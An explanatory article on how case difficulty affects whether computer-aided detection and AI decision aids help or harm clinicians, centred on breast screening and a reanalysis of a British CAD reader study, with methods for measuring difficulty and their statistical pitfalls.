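# Case difficulty and whether clinical decision support helps or harms

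## What do decision aids do, and why might one help on some cases and harm on others?

A clinical decision aid is software that advises a clinician about a case but leaves the decision to the clinician. For example, it may mark suspicious areas on an X-ray or warn a doctor who is about to prescribe a harmful combination of drugs. Aids are meant to correct some of the clinician's mistakes by providing a second source of information. But aids also make mistakes, and a clinician who relies on one can get a case wrong that they would have judged correctly alone. Whether an aid corrects more mistakes than it causes may depend on the difficulty of the case, meaning the chance that a randomly chosen clinician would get it wrong without the aid.

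Much of the evidence comes from breast screening, where the decision is yes or no, later diagnoses reveal many of the errors, and large numbers of women are screened. England's programme alone screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25 and found 19,291 cancers, or 9.0 for every 1,000 women, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026).

### From the image to the recall decision

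The English programme invites women every three years from about the age of 50 until they turn 71. At the appointment, as *Your guide to NHS breast screening* (2025) describes it, a mammographer takes two X-rays of each breast, one from above and one from the side. These images, the mammograms, go to a reader: the professional who interprets them, usually a radiologist, a radiographer or a breast clinician. The reader looks for signs such as a mass, a cluster of tiny calcium deposits or an asymmetry, and compares the images with earlier ones if the service has them. Then the reader decides whether to recall the woman, that is, to call her back for further tests, which may include an ultrasound scan and a biopsy. (NHS paperwork also has an outcome named "routine recall", which confusingly means the opposite: no further tests, and another invitation in three years.)

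In England, a second reader then examines the same images. The programme's rules, *Breast screening: guidance for image reading* (2024), require this double reading. The second reader may work without knowing the first reader's opinion, though the accompanying paperwork sometimes reveals it. If the two disagree, a third reader or a small panel decides. Double reading takes a lot of expert time. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* (Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker, 2019) cites a survey of 257 radiologists in the United States, 72% of whom did not use double reading for screening mammograms. Decision aids have appealed partly because software might replace the second reader.

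Two rates describe how well a reader or a programme performs. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases called positive, and specificity is the share of healthy cases called negative. Judging performance requires both, because a reader who recalled every woman would have perfect sensitivity but zero specificity.

Calculating sensitivity requires counting the cancers that screening missed. Many of these are found as interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. According to the English guidance, *Breast screening: reporting, classification and monitoring of interval cancers* (2024), about 9 of every 1,000 women screened have a cancer found at the screen and about 3 have an interval cancer later. If all 12 count as diseased, the programme's sensitivity is 9 out of 12, or 75%. The programme recalls about 40 of the 1,000 for further tests, including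 roughly 31 of the 988 women without cancer, so specificity is close to 97%.

That 75% understates how well the readers perform. When specialists review the earlier mammograms, they find no visible cancer in about 80% of interval cancer cases, and in another 13% they find changes so subtle that most readers would have missed them. Most readers would have detected the remaining 7%, or about one woman in every 5,000 screened. Plain oversights are therefore rare in a programme with double reading, and an aid that corrected only those would find few extra cancers. It could find more among the subtle 13%, but only if it performs well on hard cases.

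### Where the aid comes in

In the oldest arrangement, the clinician sees the aid's advice after a first look at the case. In June 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the ImageChecker M1000, a program that marks regions of a mammogram for the radiologist's attention. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record specifies that the marks come after the initial reading, to reduce oversights. The radiologist interprets the mammogram as usual, then switches on the program to see its marks. If a mark falls on something the radiologist had overlooked, the radiologist examines the spot and may revise the decision.

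Software of this kind is called computer-aided detection, or CAD. A CAD prompt marks a place for the reader to check and gives no diagnosis. *Computer Aided Detection*, by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, notes that the labelling also warned users not to dismiss a finding because the device had left it unmarked. Developers set these programs to place many marks. The ImageChecker reportedly prompted up to 90% of cancers, but one study counted an average of 2.06 prompts per case. Fewer than one woman in a hundred has a cancer for the program to find, so nearly all the prompts a screening reader sees are false.

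CAD here means the technology of about 1998 to 2015, before deep learning. Its designers largely specified by hand which properties of an image should count as suspicious. Masud and colleagues report that its use with digital screening mammograms in the United States rose from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012. CAD remained common after 2015, and 92% of American digital mammography practices in one survey still had it in 2016.

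The later systems, known as modern AI, are deep neural networks that learn from examples what a cancer looks like. *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings* attributes their progress mainly to screening programmes' huge stores of digital mammograms, which include the radiologist's assessment. One widely studied product is Transpara, from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the company trained version 1.7 on more than 200,000 mammograms, over 10,000 of them with biopsy-proven cancers. The software highlights suspicious regions and scores each from 1 to 100, so a reader learns how suspicious it rates a region, which a CAD mark alone does not show. It also scores the whole examination from 1 to 10.

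Readers often see these scores when they first look at the image. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* describes a screening programme in which ten radiologists read the examinations with the AI's findings already in view and still decided whom to recall.

Other aids suggest an answer. For a mammogram, this may be a BI-RADS category, a grade on the standard scale for reporting how suspicious the image looks. Outside imaging, it may be a diagnosis, as in the support system for assessing childhood autism in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*.

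How and when an aid presents its advice is likely to affect how much influence the advice has. A reader who forms an opinion before the prompts appear can weigh them against it, whereas a reader who sees a score from the start may never form an independent view. The FDA's guidance on testing such devices, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), lists the timing of the advice and the number of marks among the factors that can change a clinician's performance.

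### When the advice is wrong

An aid miss is a diseased case in which the aid fails to mark or flag the disease. As Alberdi and colleagues define it, CAD misses a cancer when it places no prompts or places them only where there is no cancer. If at least one prompt falls on the cancer, the program has got the case right, however many false prompts it also places. On a healthy case, any prompt is an error.

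An aid's error does harm only if it changes what the clinician does. Automation bias refers to errors that people make because they follow an aid's wrong advice or take the absence of a warning as reassurance. The term comes from aviation research by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who described people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software). They divided these errors into two kinds. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a reader misses a cancer that has no prompt. In a commission error, the person accepts incorrect output from the aid, as when a reader recalls a healthy woman because of a false prompt.

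Both kinds also occur outside mammography. Lyell and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, compared prescribing with and without computerised alerts. Correct alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support, which included both missing and false alerts, increased them by 86.6%.

Wrong advice can mislead even very experienced clinicians. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested BI-RADS category. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. The advice was simulated and wrong on 12 of the 40 test cases, so the result shows how readers can respond to bad advice but gives little indication of how often they would receive it in a clinic.

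In the autism study, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the system suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% of the time when it did not. This gap is consistent with automation bias, which is how the study interprets it. But if an aid tends to fail on cases that are also hard for people, clinicians would do worse on those cases even without it. Measuring how much of the gap the advice caused therefore requires knowing how clinicians perform on the same cases unaided.

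### Reader studies and population studies

A reader study provides that comparison. A group of readers interprets old cases, whose true outcomes the researchers know, with the aid and without it. In the fullest version, every reader reads every case both ways. For aids that show their advice from the start, the two readings happen in separate sessions, which the FDA recommends holding at least four weeks apart so that readers do not remember the images. Because the same cases appear in both conditions, researchers can see which cancers readers found only with the aid and which only without it.

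These studies are artificial, partly because no patient is waiting for the result and partly because researchers add extra cancers. Cancer is so rare in screening that a natural sample would need thousands of women to yield a few dozen cases of it. In a British CAD study whose data Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed, 60 of the 180 cases were cancers. The FDA warns in its guidance that such enrichment is likely to alter how readers perform. A reader who expects cancer in one case out of three may well search differently from one who expects it in one out of a hundred.

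A population study counts the cancers a screening programme finds in routine practice, the women it recalls and, given enough time, the interval cancers that appear. Because readers are doing their ordinary work, the results bear directly on whether a health service should buy the aid. However, each woman's mammogram normally gets its official reading either with the aid or without it, so nobody learns what the same readers would have decided the other way. Researchers have to compare groups of women, who may differ in other respects unless they were randomly assigned. The comparison gives a difference in totals, and these can stay the same even if the aid changes which women are recalled or have their cancers found.

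### How a gain and a loss can cancel out

As an invented example, suppose that 100 women with cancer attend screening, and that 75 of the cancers are easy to see and 25 are hard. Without the aid, readers find 90% of the easy cancers and 40% of the hard ones. The aid raises sensitivity by 2 percentage points for the easy cancers and lowers it by 6 for the hard ones.

| Invented example | Cancers | Found without the aid | Found with the aid | Change |
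|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75 | 67.5 (90%) | 69.0 (92%) | +1.5 |
| Hard | 25 | 10.0 (40%) | 8.5 (34%) | −1.5 |
| All | 100 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 0 |

The fractions are averages over many such groups of women. The aid has moved the risk of a missed cancer from one set of women to another, but overall sensitivity is 77.5% with or without it, so a study that reported only this figure would show no effect. Alberdi and colleagues found similar opposing effects in the British CAD data, which showed no effect on average.

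The zero also depends on the mix of cases, because with these effects gains and losses balance only when exactly a quarter of the cancers are hard. If a tenth were hard, clinicians would detect 1.2 more cancers per 100 with the aid, and if half were, they would detect 2 fewer. Two sound studies of the same aid could therefore reach opposite conclusions because they included different shares of hard cases.

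Why would an aid help on one group and harm on the other? The outcome on a case depends on how often the reader is right alone, how often the aid is right, and how the reader responds to it. For a group of similar cancers, let *s* be the reader's sensitivity without the aid and *a* the share of the cancers that the aid marks correctly. Let *r*₁ be the reader's sensitivity when the aid has marked the cancer and *r*₀ the sensitivity when it has missed. Then, provided the marked and the missed cancers in the group are equally hard for the unaided reader,

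change in sensitivity = *a*(*r*₁ − *s*) + (1 − *a*)(*r*₀ − *s*).

The first term is the benefit of correct prompts. The second is normally zero or negative, and it is the cost of aid misses.

Another set of invented numbers reproduces the table. Suppose the aid marks 90% of the easy cancers. A correct prompt raises the reader's sensitivity from 90% to 93%, and a miss lowers it to 83%. Correct prompts then add 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points and misses subtract 0.1 × 7 = 0.7, for a net gain of 2 points. Suppose the aid marks only 40% of the hard cancers, where a correct prompt raises sensitivity from 40% to 46% and a miss lowers it to 26%. Correct prompts then add 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 points and misses subtract 0.6 × 14 = 8.4, for a net loss of 6 points. A correct prompt raises sensitivity twice as much on a hard cancer as on an easy one, but the aid still does harm on the hard cancers because it misses most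 of them and the reader takes the missing prompt as a reason not to recall.

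## How is the difficulty of a case defined and measured?

In the invented example above, 25 of the cancers are assumed to be hard. A real study has to measure difficulty to sort its cases, and a poor measurement can make an aid appear to help on hard cases when it has no effect.

For a cancer, difficulty is the probability that a randomly chosen unaided reader does not recall the woman, and for a healthy case it is the probability that the reader does. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, used this definition for the cancers in the British CAD study. They could not observe the probability directly, so they estimated it by counting the errors of 50 readers who had interpreted 60 cancers without CAD. For 18 of the cancers, all 50 readers recalled the woman, so the estimated difficulty was zero. The average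 estimate for all 60 was 0.24.

The measured difficulty of a case depends on who reads it. Lewis, Wells and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, gave 35 readers the same 30 mammograms, ten of them with cancer. Final-year trainees found 53.3% of the cancers on average, and radiologists with up to ten years' experience found 72.2%. If a cancer's difficulty is the share of readers who missed it, the ten cancers had an average difficulty of about 0.47 for the trainees and 0.28 for these radiologists.

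Difficulty also depends on the surrounding cases. Boutis, Cano and colleagues (2016), in *Interpretation difficulty of normal versus abnormal radiographs using a pediatric example*, cite an experiment in which readers found a nodule on a chest X-ray harder to spot when the X-ray was among many normal ones. Difficulty measured in a test set with many cancers may therefore understate how hard the same cases would be in routine screening.

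Healthy cases vary in difficulty too. In the study by Lewis and colleagues, more than half of the readers wrongly called two of the 20 healthy mammograms suspicious. *A Machine Learning Model Based on Global Mammographic Radiomic Features* describes an attempt to predict from the image alone which healthy mammograms trainees will find hardest. But most research on difficulty in mammography is about cancers.

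### How many readers does an estimate need?

Six readers give only a rough estimate of a cancer's difficulty. If three of them miss it, the estimate is 50%, but a cancer that only 12% of all readers would miss could produce the same result by chance. The table gives exact 95% confidence intervals for the true difficulty at a given count of misses.

| Readers | If no reader errs | If half of the readers err |
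|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0% to 46% | 12% to 88% |
| 20 | 0% to 17% | 27% to 73% |
| 50 | 0% to 7% | 36% to 64% |
| 200 | 0% to 2% | 43% to 57% |

Six readers are barely enough to distinguish an easy case from a hard one. Fifty are enough to separate the extremes, but if the cutoff between easy and hard is 50% reader accuracy, many cases near it will be misclassified. Few reader studies have even 50 readers, so researchers often use other signs that a case is hard.

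### Expert ratings, case features and other substitutes

One way to measure difficulty is to ask experienced readers. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) had 19 readers interpret 60 cases without CAD, 30 of them cancers. Six of the 19, whom the heads of their screening centres considered among the most senior or experienced, later looked at the cancers again, knowing where each one was and whether it was a mass or a calcification. They rated the quality of the films, the density of the breast tissue, and how hard the signs were to detect and to interpret. They also estimated what proportion of readers would recall each cancer, on a scale from nearly all to nearly none. Their average estimate for each cancer had a correlation of 0.843 with the number of readers who had recalled it.

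So senior readers, at least as a group, can rank cancers by difficulty fairly well. But they had an advantage, because they could look up their own earlier decisions, which were among the 19 they were trying to predict. The correlation would also have been just as high if the six had underestimated every recall rate by 20 percentage points, because correlation doesn't measure constant error.

Difficulty can also be defined by features of the case. Readers can assess breast density before anyone knows whether the woman has cancer, but they can judge a lesion's type and size only after someone has found it. Features can also explain why a case is hard. Boutis and colleagues studied 234 ankle X-rays of children and found that normal ones were harder to read if the child was younger, the outer ankle was tender, or the image showed a secondary ossification centre, a separate patch of growing bone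 that a novice might mistake for a fracture.

A feature such as breast density describes a group of cases, so it can misjudge the difficulty of individual ones. Some cancers in dense breasts are obvious. A feature can also be correlated with the diagnosis. In the test set of Lewis and colleagues, 80% of the healthy cases but only 40% of the cancers were in dense breasts. Comparing dense with non-dense breasts across the whole set would therefore mean comparing a group in which 20% had cancer with one in which 60% did.

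Screening records already label cancers as screen-detected or interval. Interval cancers are harder on average, since readers missed them at the screen. But the label reflects a single screening round, with one or two readers and perhaps an arbitrator, which is too few people to measure difficulty well. The British CAD study included 20 interval cancers, all of which a panel had judged in retrospect to be readers' errors. Only 15 of the study's 60 cancers had a difficulty of 50% or more, so there must have been at least five interval cancers that most readers recalled.

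Researchers can use disagreement among readers to measure difficulty without knowing the right answer. *Assessing Agreement between Multiple Raters with Missing Rating Information*, on the grading of breast tumours, found that consensus was unclear for about 15 samples, while raters placed some others almost unanimously in the lowest or highest grade. But readers can agree and be wrong. If a case's difficulty *d* is the share of readers who get it wrong, two randomly chosen readers disagree with probability 2*d*(1 − *d*). This is 50% when half of readers err, but 18% both when one in ten errs and when nine in ten do, so measuring difficulty by disagreement makes a cancer that nearly everyone misses look as easy as one that nearly everyone finds.

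Readers may also disagree because they use different thresholds for a positive diagnosis. Across the 61 raters in *Identifying clusters of raters with a common notion*, a study of acid wear on teeth, the share of cases diagnosed as positive ranged from 12% to 90%. If the raters with the lowest and highest shares judged the same cases, they disagreed on at least 78% of them, and most of those cases may not have been hard.

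Finally, an AI can supply a measure of its own uncertainty. Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy*, tested a model that suggests the cause of a patient's hoarseness from voice recordings. They ran the model on each recording and on every combination of a patient's recordings, typically seven runs in all, and showed clinicians what share of the runs favoured the suggested diagnosis. This share measures how stable the output is. It is not a calibrated probability of being right, because a model can give the same wrong answer seven times. Clinicians' improvement with the aid did not vary appreciably with this share. Uncertainty scores may still help in deciding which cases to send to a clinician, but a case that is difficult for the model can be easy for clinicians.

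### Item response theory

Measuring a case's difficulty by counting errors treats all clinicians as equally skilled. That does little harm if every clinician assesses every case, but in many studies they do not. Hou and colleagues gave each of 32 clinicians 25 patients, and between one and 11 clinicians assessed each patient. A case assessed by weaker clinicians would look harder than it was.

Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the ability of the readers and the difficulty of the cases together. In the version that *Assessing Confidence in AI-Assisted Grading of Physics Exams through Psychometrics* (2024) applies to exam questions, the probability of a correct answer is

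P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(ability − difficulty))).

A reader's ability and a case's difficulty lie on the same scale. When they are equal, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so a case's difficulty is the ability at which a reader has an even chance of getting it right. The case's discrimination, *a*, determines how much ability matters. If *a* is 1, a reader one unit above the difficulty is right 73% of the time, and a reader one unit below is right 27% of the time. If *a* is 2, those figures are 88% and 12%. If *a* is near zero, good and bad readers do about equally well.

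The difficulty in this formula is a position on a scale and can be negative. Averaging the probability of an error over the abilities of all readers in the population converts this number back into case difficulty as defined above. Some versions of the model, including the one in *Face Identification Proficiency Test Designed Using Item Response Theory* (2021), add a guessing parameter because even someone who sees nothing useful will sometimes be right.

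Boutis and colleagues applied the simplest version, the Rasch model, in which *a* is the same for every case. Their 130 participants, two-thirds of them medical students, made 16,535 judgements of the 234 ankle X-rays. The median difficulty was −0.58 for normal X-rays and +0.99 for abnormal ones. This gap of 1.57 means that any given reader's odds of a correct answer were almost five times as high for the median normal X-ray as for the median abnormal one. The two groups overlapped considerably, though, and some normal X-rays were among the hardest.

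Part of that gap comes from the scoring. To get credit for an abnormal X-ray, participants had to mark the right spot as well as call it abnormal, whereas for a normal X-ray they only had to call it normal. Participants also received feedback after every case and improved over time, which violates the model's assumption that each person's ability stays fixed.

When everyone answers every question, difficulty estimates from an item response model differ little from the plain share of wrong answers. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) compared the two measures on AI models answering medical examination questions and found correlations between 0.96 and 0.98 in each of 11 topics. Item response models are most useful when readers see different cases, and they can also show which cases separate good readers from poor ones.

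Measuring each reader's ability with a single number does not automatically account for differences in how much suspicion readers need before they recall a woman. The face identification study illustrates the problem with people judging whether two photographs show the same person. Someone reluctant to answer "same" will do well on pairs of different people and badly on matching pairs, so the matching pairs will look hard. In mammography, a group of readers who recall many women will make the cancers look easy and the healthy cases look hard. A single number cannot capture both skill and readiness to recall, so analysing cancers and healthy cases separately is safer.

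Medical researchers have also used item response theory the other way round, to place patients on a scale of severity. *Hip psychometrics* (Baldwin, Bernstein and Wainer, 2009) applied it to medical diagnosis, and *Application of a Bayesian graded response model to characterize areas of disagreement* plots response curves for two surgeons grading hip fractures. The hard patients are those whose severity is near the point where a surgeon switches from one grade to the next.

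### Regression to the mean

The natural way to test whether an aid helps more on hard cases gives a misleading answer, even when the error counts are good and the aid has no effect. Researchers call a case hard if many readers missed it without the aid, and then check how much better those readers did with it.

Suppose a large set of cancers all have the same true difficulty, meaning that each reader has a 30% chance of missing any one of them. Ten readers interpret each cancer, first alone and later with an aid that they ignore completely. By chance, about 15% of the cancers will have five or more misses in the unaided reading, and the average miss rate in this "hard" group will be 54%. Another 15% will have one miss or none, with an average miss rate of 8%. In the aided reading, the average miss rate in both groups returns to 30%. The aid appears to have cut the miss rate on hard cancers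 by 24 percentage points and raised it on easy cancers by 22.

This is regression to the mean. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* explains that it occurs whenever two paired measurements are not perfectly correlated. A student with an extremely high mark in one exam will on average get a less extreme mark in the next, because some of the luck behind the first mark will not recur. The effect is stronger when the measurement is less reliable. *Regressive research*, which concerns experiments on unconscious perception, describes the extreme case. If researchers select people with a test no better than a coin toss, the selected group's expected score on the other measure is simply the overall average.

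Sorting readers by skill creates the same problem. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) points out that an unusually poor unaided reading lowers a radiologist's measured ability and increases the measured improvement with AI. Weak readers will then seem to gain from an aid and strong readers to lose, regardless of the aid's real effect. The 2013 re-analysis of the British CAD study used the same unaided readings to measure difficulty, ability and the effect of CAD, so its results need checking for both artefacts.

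### Cancers that nobody could see

A cancer can also have a high miss rate because the image shows no sign of it. Such a cancer is called occult rather than hard, because neither greater skill nor a better prompt could help a reader recognise it.

Alberdi and colleagues looked for occult cancers among their 30 cancers. For seven of them, at least three of the six senior readers expected few or no colleagues to recall the woman. For five of these seven, at least two readers said they could not see the cancer even with a magnifying glass. The researchers classed one of the seven as visible but difficult and the other six as probably occult. The senior readers had mostly rated these six as having dense tissue and poor film quality.

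Leaving out the six supposedly occult cancers raised the unaided readers' average sensitivity from 68% to 73%, a smaller rise than one would expect if those cancers had truly been invisible. The average reader recalled 20.4 of all 30 cancers and 17.5 of the remaining 24, and so must have recalled about 2.9 of the six. That is nearly half, compared with 14% of the healthy cases. Either some of the six were visible, or something else on the films prompted the recall. Either way, the senior readers seem to have greatly underestimated how many colleagues would recall these women, even though their ratings put the cancers in roughly the right order.

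Occult cancers, which show no visible sign on a mammogram, can distort the measured effect of an aid. Suppose readers recall 14% of women whose mammograms show nothing suspicious, but only 10% when an aid reassures them. Sensitivity for occult cancers then also falls from 14% to 10%. Readers catch fewer of these cancers by chance, but the aid has not caused them to overlook any visible sign. If a study counts these cancers as hard, the aid will appear to make readers miss hard cancers. Reporting the results with and without the probable occult cancers, as Alberdi and colleagues did, at least shows how much these cancers affect the results.

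### Hard for people and hard for the machine

Povyakalo and colleagues defined a case's difficulty for CAD separately, as the probability that the program fails to prompt the cancer correctly. Separating it from difficulty for users matters because an aid can correct many of its users' errors if it fails on different cases than they do, but not if it fails on the same ones.

Studies blur the distinction when they treat the cases the AI got wrong as the hard cases. In the voice study, clinicians working alone were right in 55.2% of assessments where the AI was right and in 38.6% where it was wrong. The AI therefore erred more often on patients whom clinicians also found hard, but clinicians still got more than a third of the assessments right where the AI was wrong.

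Lewis and colleagues found much less overlap. More than half of their readers erred on six of the 30 mammograms and the AI erred on seven, but only one mammogram was in both groups. They take this as a sign that people and AI could complement each other, but the evidence is weak with so few cases. Independent errors would produce an overlap of about one mammogram on average, but a moderate correlation could easily produce the same result. The researchers also used the same 30 mammograms to choose the AI's threshold for calling a case positive, which overstates its performance.

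### Separate readings and mixed models

Researchers can avoid regression to the mean by using separate readings to measure difficulty and the aid's effect. The cleanest way is to recruit a separate panel. In *Using Radiomics-Based Machine Learning to Create Targeted Test Sets*, two groups of radiologists, one of 20 and one of 16, read the same 60 mammograms of dense breasts. With two such groups, researchers could sort the cases by one group's errors and test the aid on the other group. The panel should resemble the readers in the trial, since a case that is hard for one group may be easy for another.

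Having the same people rate difficulty and take part as readers is not always a serious problem. *A machine learning model based on readers' characteristics to predict their performances* took its difficulty scores from five radiologists whose results were also in the analysis. It acknowledges the possible bias, but the five made up less than 0.56% of the sample. The overlap could matter more in a small study, since five readers would be half of a sample of ten.

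If a second panel is too expensive, researchers can split the readers they have. They might sort cases by the errors of half the readers, measure the aid's effect in the other half, then swap the halves. With leave-one-out estimation, they analyze each reader's result on a case using a difficulty score calculated from all the other readers. Martin used a similar method to measure ability, with data on 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI. For each radiologist and patient, he calculated the radiologist's unaided accuracy on all the other patients. Splitting removes the false pattern but not the sampling error, so difficulty scores from few readers will still make a real difference between easy and hard cases look smaller than it is.

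The analysis also has to respect the structure of the data. Fifty readers and 60 cancers yield 3,000 readings, but these are not 3,000 independent pieces of evidence, because readings by the same person resemble each other and so do readings of the same case. The usual solution is a mixed model:

log-odds of a correct decision = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × aid + *β*₂ × difficulty + *β*₃ × aid × difficulty + *u* + *v*.

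The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. "Aid" is 1 for a reading with the aid and 0 for one without. *u* and *v* are random effects. *u* is how much better or worse a particular reader is than average, and *v* is how much easier or harder a particular case is than average. The model assumes that each comes from a bell-shaped distribution, so it pulls extreme estimates based on few readings towards the average. *The Hidden Variable in Radiological Accuracy* used random effects for reader and image to compare monitors, and Hou and colleagues used them for clinician and patient.

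The coefficient of interest is the interaction, *β*₃, which measures how the aid's effect changes as cases get harder. The effect surely also varies among cases of equal difficulty, so the model needs another random effect for that variation. Otherwise, the estimate of *β*₃ will seem more precise than it is.

An interaction in log-odds does not translate directly into extra cancers found. Suppose an aid multiplies the odds of a correct decision by 1.5 on every case, so that the interaction term *β*₃ is zero. A reader who finds 90% of easy cancers without the aid will find 93% with it, and one who finds 40% of hard cancers will find 50%. The aid therefore adds about three times as many percentage points on the hard cancers. Studies should report effects in both log-odds and percentage points.

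### Why an interaction needs more hard cases

A study estimates the interaction between an aid and case difficulty less precisely than the aid's average effect, because the interaction is the difference between two effects, each estimated from only some of the cases. Suppose the aid's effect varies from case to case with variance *σ*² among both easy and hard cancers. With 60 cancers, the average effect has a variance of *σ*²/60. If 15 of the 60 are hard, the difference in effect between hard and easy cancers has a variance of *σ*²/15 + *σ*²/45, which is 5.3 times as large.

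Adding only hard cases would not make the estimate of the difference as precise as that of the average, because the 45 easy cancers would still contribute *σ*²/45 to its variance, which is already more than *σ*²/60. The smallest sample that achieves this precision has 120 hard and 120 easy cancers, which is four times as many cancers in all and eight times as many hard ones. If the difference is only half as large as the average effect, detecting it equally reliably quadruples that number. Adding readers helps only up to a point, because it improves the estimate for each cancer but does not show how the aid would affect other cancers.

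An interaction is easier to detect when an aid helps on easy cases and harms on hard ones, because the difference between the two effects is then larger than the average effect. In the invented example at the start, the difference was 8 percentage points and the average was zero. Even so, a study that finds no interaction may be too small to detect one. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* tested whether skinfold artefacts, lines on the X-ray that can resemble the edge of the lung, changed how much AI helped with spotting a collapsed lung. The interaction was far from significant (*p* = 0.90), but a *p*-value alone cannot establish that the AI helped equally with and without the artefacts. Judging that requires the confidence interval, which gives the range of differences compatible with the data.

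Hard cancers are also scarce. If there are 12 cancers per 1,000 women screened and a quarter of them are hard, a programme has to screen 40,000 women to collect 120 hard cases. Researchers can collect them faster from archives, but then they have to rely on old films and on somebody's judgement of which cancers were visible.

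## Which readers and which cancers gained or lost from CAD prompts in mammography?

The British CAD study is the best source on this question, because each of its 50 readers judged every case twice, once with CAD and once without. Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005, *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts*) ran it at five English screening centres between January 2001 and July 2002. The readers were 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians. Screening had detected 40 of the study's 60 cancers and missed the other 20. For those 20, the readers saw the mammograms on which the cancer had been missed.

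In both conditions, readers had the films on a viewer and a digitised copy on paper. With CAD, the paper copy also showed the R2 ImageChecker's prompts. Each reader did the two readings in random order and made recall decisions as if nobody else would read the case.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) report in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* that CAD made no significant difference to sensitivity or specificity. Readers missed 24.7% of cancers without CAD and 24.2% with it, and they recalled 18.3% of healthy women without CAD and 18.2% with it.

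Of the 741 misses without CAD, 314 were on cancers that the program had prompted correctly. If readers had recalled every prompted cancer and kept all their other correct decisions, sensitivity would have risen by 10.5 percentage points, but it rose by only about half a point. Taylor and colleagues suggest three reasons for the small gain: CAD placed too many false prompts, it was poor at finding subtle cancers, and its prompts could not help a reader decide what a suspicious area was.

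### Estimating the effect for each reader and cancer

An average this close to zero could mean that readers ignored the prompts or that gains and losses cancelled out. To find out which, Povyakalo and colleagues re-analysed the decisions about the 60 cancers, using each reading (one reader's decision about one cancer) as the unit of analysis.

The analysis described each reading by the difficulty of the cancer, *d*, and the reader's discriminating ability, *s*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Both came from the readings without CAD. A reader who recalls 75% of the cancers and 18% of the healthy women has an ability of 0.57, which was the average. Abilities ranged from 0.37 to 0.76.

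Povyakalo and colleagues then fitted two logistic regression models. One estimated the probability that a reader of ability *s* recalls a cancer of difficulty *d* without CAD, and the other estimated the same probability with CAD. The impact of CAD is the difference:

impact(*d*, *s*) = *p*(recall with CAD) − *p*(recall without CAD).

A positive impact means that CAD helps readers of that ability on cancers of that difficulty. To build each model, the researchers started with a constant and let a computer add terms from a list that included powers of *d* and *s* and products of the two. A term stayed only if it improved the fit by more than a set penalty for complexity. Both final models included products of difficulty and ability, so the estimated effect of difficulty depends on the reader's ability.

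The largest estimated gain from CAD prompts was for a reader of ability 0.51 and a cancer that 28% of readers had missed. That reader's chance of recalling the woman rose from 66% to 75%. The largest estimated loss was for a reader of ability 0.76 and a cancer that half of the readers had missed. That reader's chance of recalling the woman fell from 74% to 51%. Only one reader had an ability that high, so the second estimate depends heavily on that reader's results.

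The researchers tried two other kinds of model, including one that directly estimated the chances of CAD correcting a wrong decision and of CAD making a correct one wrong. The pattern was much the same, so it does not depend on the form of the model. But all the models used the same readings, so they could not show whether the pattern would recur in new ones.

To check the estimates against the actual decisions, Povyakalo and colleagues split the readers at an ability of 0.65 and the cancers at a difficulty of 0.5, which gave four groups of readings. The table shows each group's sensitivity without CAD and, where the paper reports it, the change with CAD.

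| | 45 easy cancers | 15 difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 44 less discriminating readers | 89.8%; rose by 1.6 points | 29.3%; change not reported |
| 6 most discriminating readers | 92.2%; change not reported | 40.4%; fell by 14.5 points |

The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.3 to 2.8 points, and the interval for the loss from 3.4 to 25.7 points.

Povyakalo and colleagues found that CAD prompts helped weaker readers on easy cancers and hurt the strongest readers on difficult ones. It would be natural to expect the opposite, since weaker readers need most help with difficult cancers and stronger readers might make careless mistakes on easy ones.

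The confidence intervals make both effects look more certain than they are. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the dividing lines after seeing where the models put the gains and losses, and they call the analysis exploratory. Choosing lines to separate gains from losses will produce some contrast even in random data, and ordinary confidence intervals don't account for that. The position of the line was also uncertain. In 2005, Alberdi and colleagues analysed the same trial and put the change from benefit to harm at a difficulty of about 0.6.

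The loss also comes from very few people and cases. On the 20 interval cancers alone, the best six readers still lost 12 points (interval 1 to 22). The researchers found no significant effect in either the cancers that CAD had prompted correctly or those it had missed when they analyzed the two sets separately.

### Did the gains and losses cancel out?

Povyakalo and colleagues conclude that the trial found no average effect because positive and negative effects cancelled out. Converting the percentages into numbers of decisions is one way to test this.

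The 44 less discriminating readers made about 1,980 decisions about the 45 easy cancers, so a gain of 0.016 means roughly 32 more correct decisions. The best six made about 90 decisions about the difficult cancers, so a loss of 0.145 means roughly 13 fewer. Together, these changes add up to about 19 more correct decisions.

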